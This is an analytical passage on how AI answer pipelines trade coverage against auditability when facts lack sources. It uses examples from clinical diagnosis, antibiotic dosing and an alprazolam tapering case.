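The information in a dropped fact may still be available elsewhere, inside the pipeline or outside it. When a filled-in fact is redundant, as most were in the tests by Kang and colleagues, dropping it loses almost nothing. Outside the pipeline, a doctor can ask a specialist who is on call, but a patient who can't get an appointment may have no other source.

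Source coverage determines how often a strict rule has to leave a fact out, but not whether a particular unsourced fact is worth using. Suppose each checked, sourced fact is worth 0.5, as in the illustration. A strict policy then gains 12 in total if the collection supports 24 of 100 candidate facts, and 47 if it supports 94. The lower share is close to the best case in the Wikipedia collection that Kang and colleagues used, and the higher share is close to the most favourable open-web check of written-out facts. A developer with poor coverage may therefore gain more by adding sources than by adjusting the rule.

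When nobody will check the output and an error would be serious, a citation adds little protection and an unsourced fact is too risky. The system should then abstain unless its developer has shown through testing that it is reliable enough for the task, as the FDA expects for a sepsis alarm.

The conditions can also favor coverage in one part of an answer and auditability in another. Suppose a hospital tool helps a doctor with a patient who has an unexplained fever. Its list of possible diagnoses can include unsourced suggestions if they are labeled, because the doctor will test each one before acting and a missing diagnosis could be the worst error. But an antibiotic dose should have a source, because a wrong dose can do harm before anyone notices, drug labels cover dosing well, and a pharmacist can look it up in a minute.

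The alprazolam case is harder. An error could cause a seizure, and the patient can't easily check a schedule or reach a prescriber through the usual routes for weeks. Sources cover the danger of stopping suddenly and the need to reduce the dose gradually, but not a ten-day plan. A pipeline that assesses each claim separately could give the sourced guidance in full, state that no guideline validates such a short schedule, and refer the patient to someone who can prescribe more. If it applied one rule to the whole answer, it would have to either give an unsupported schedule or not answer at all.
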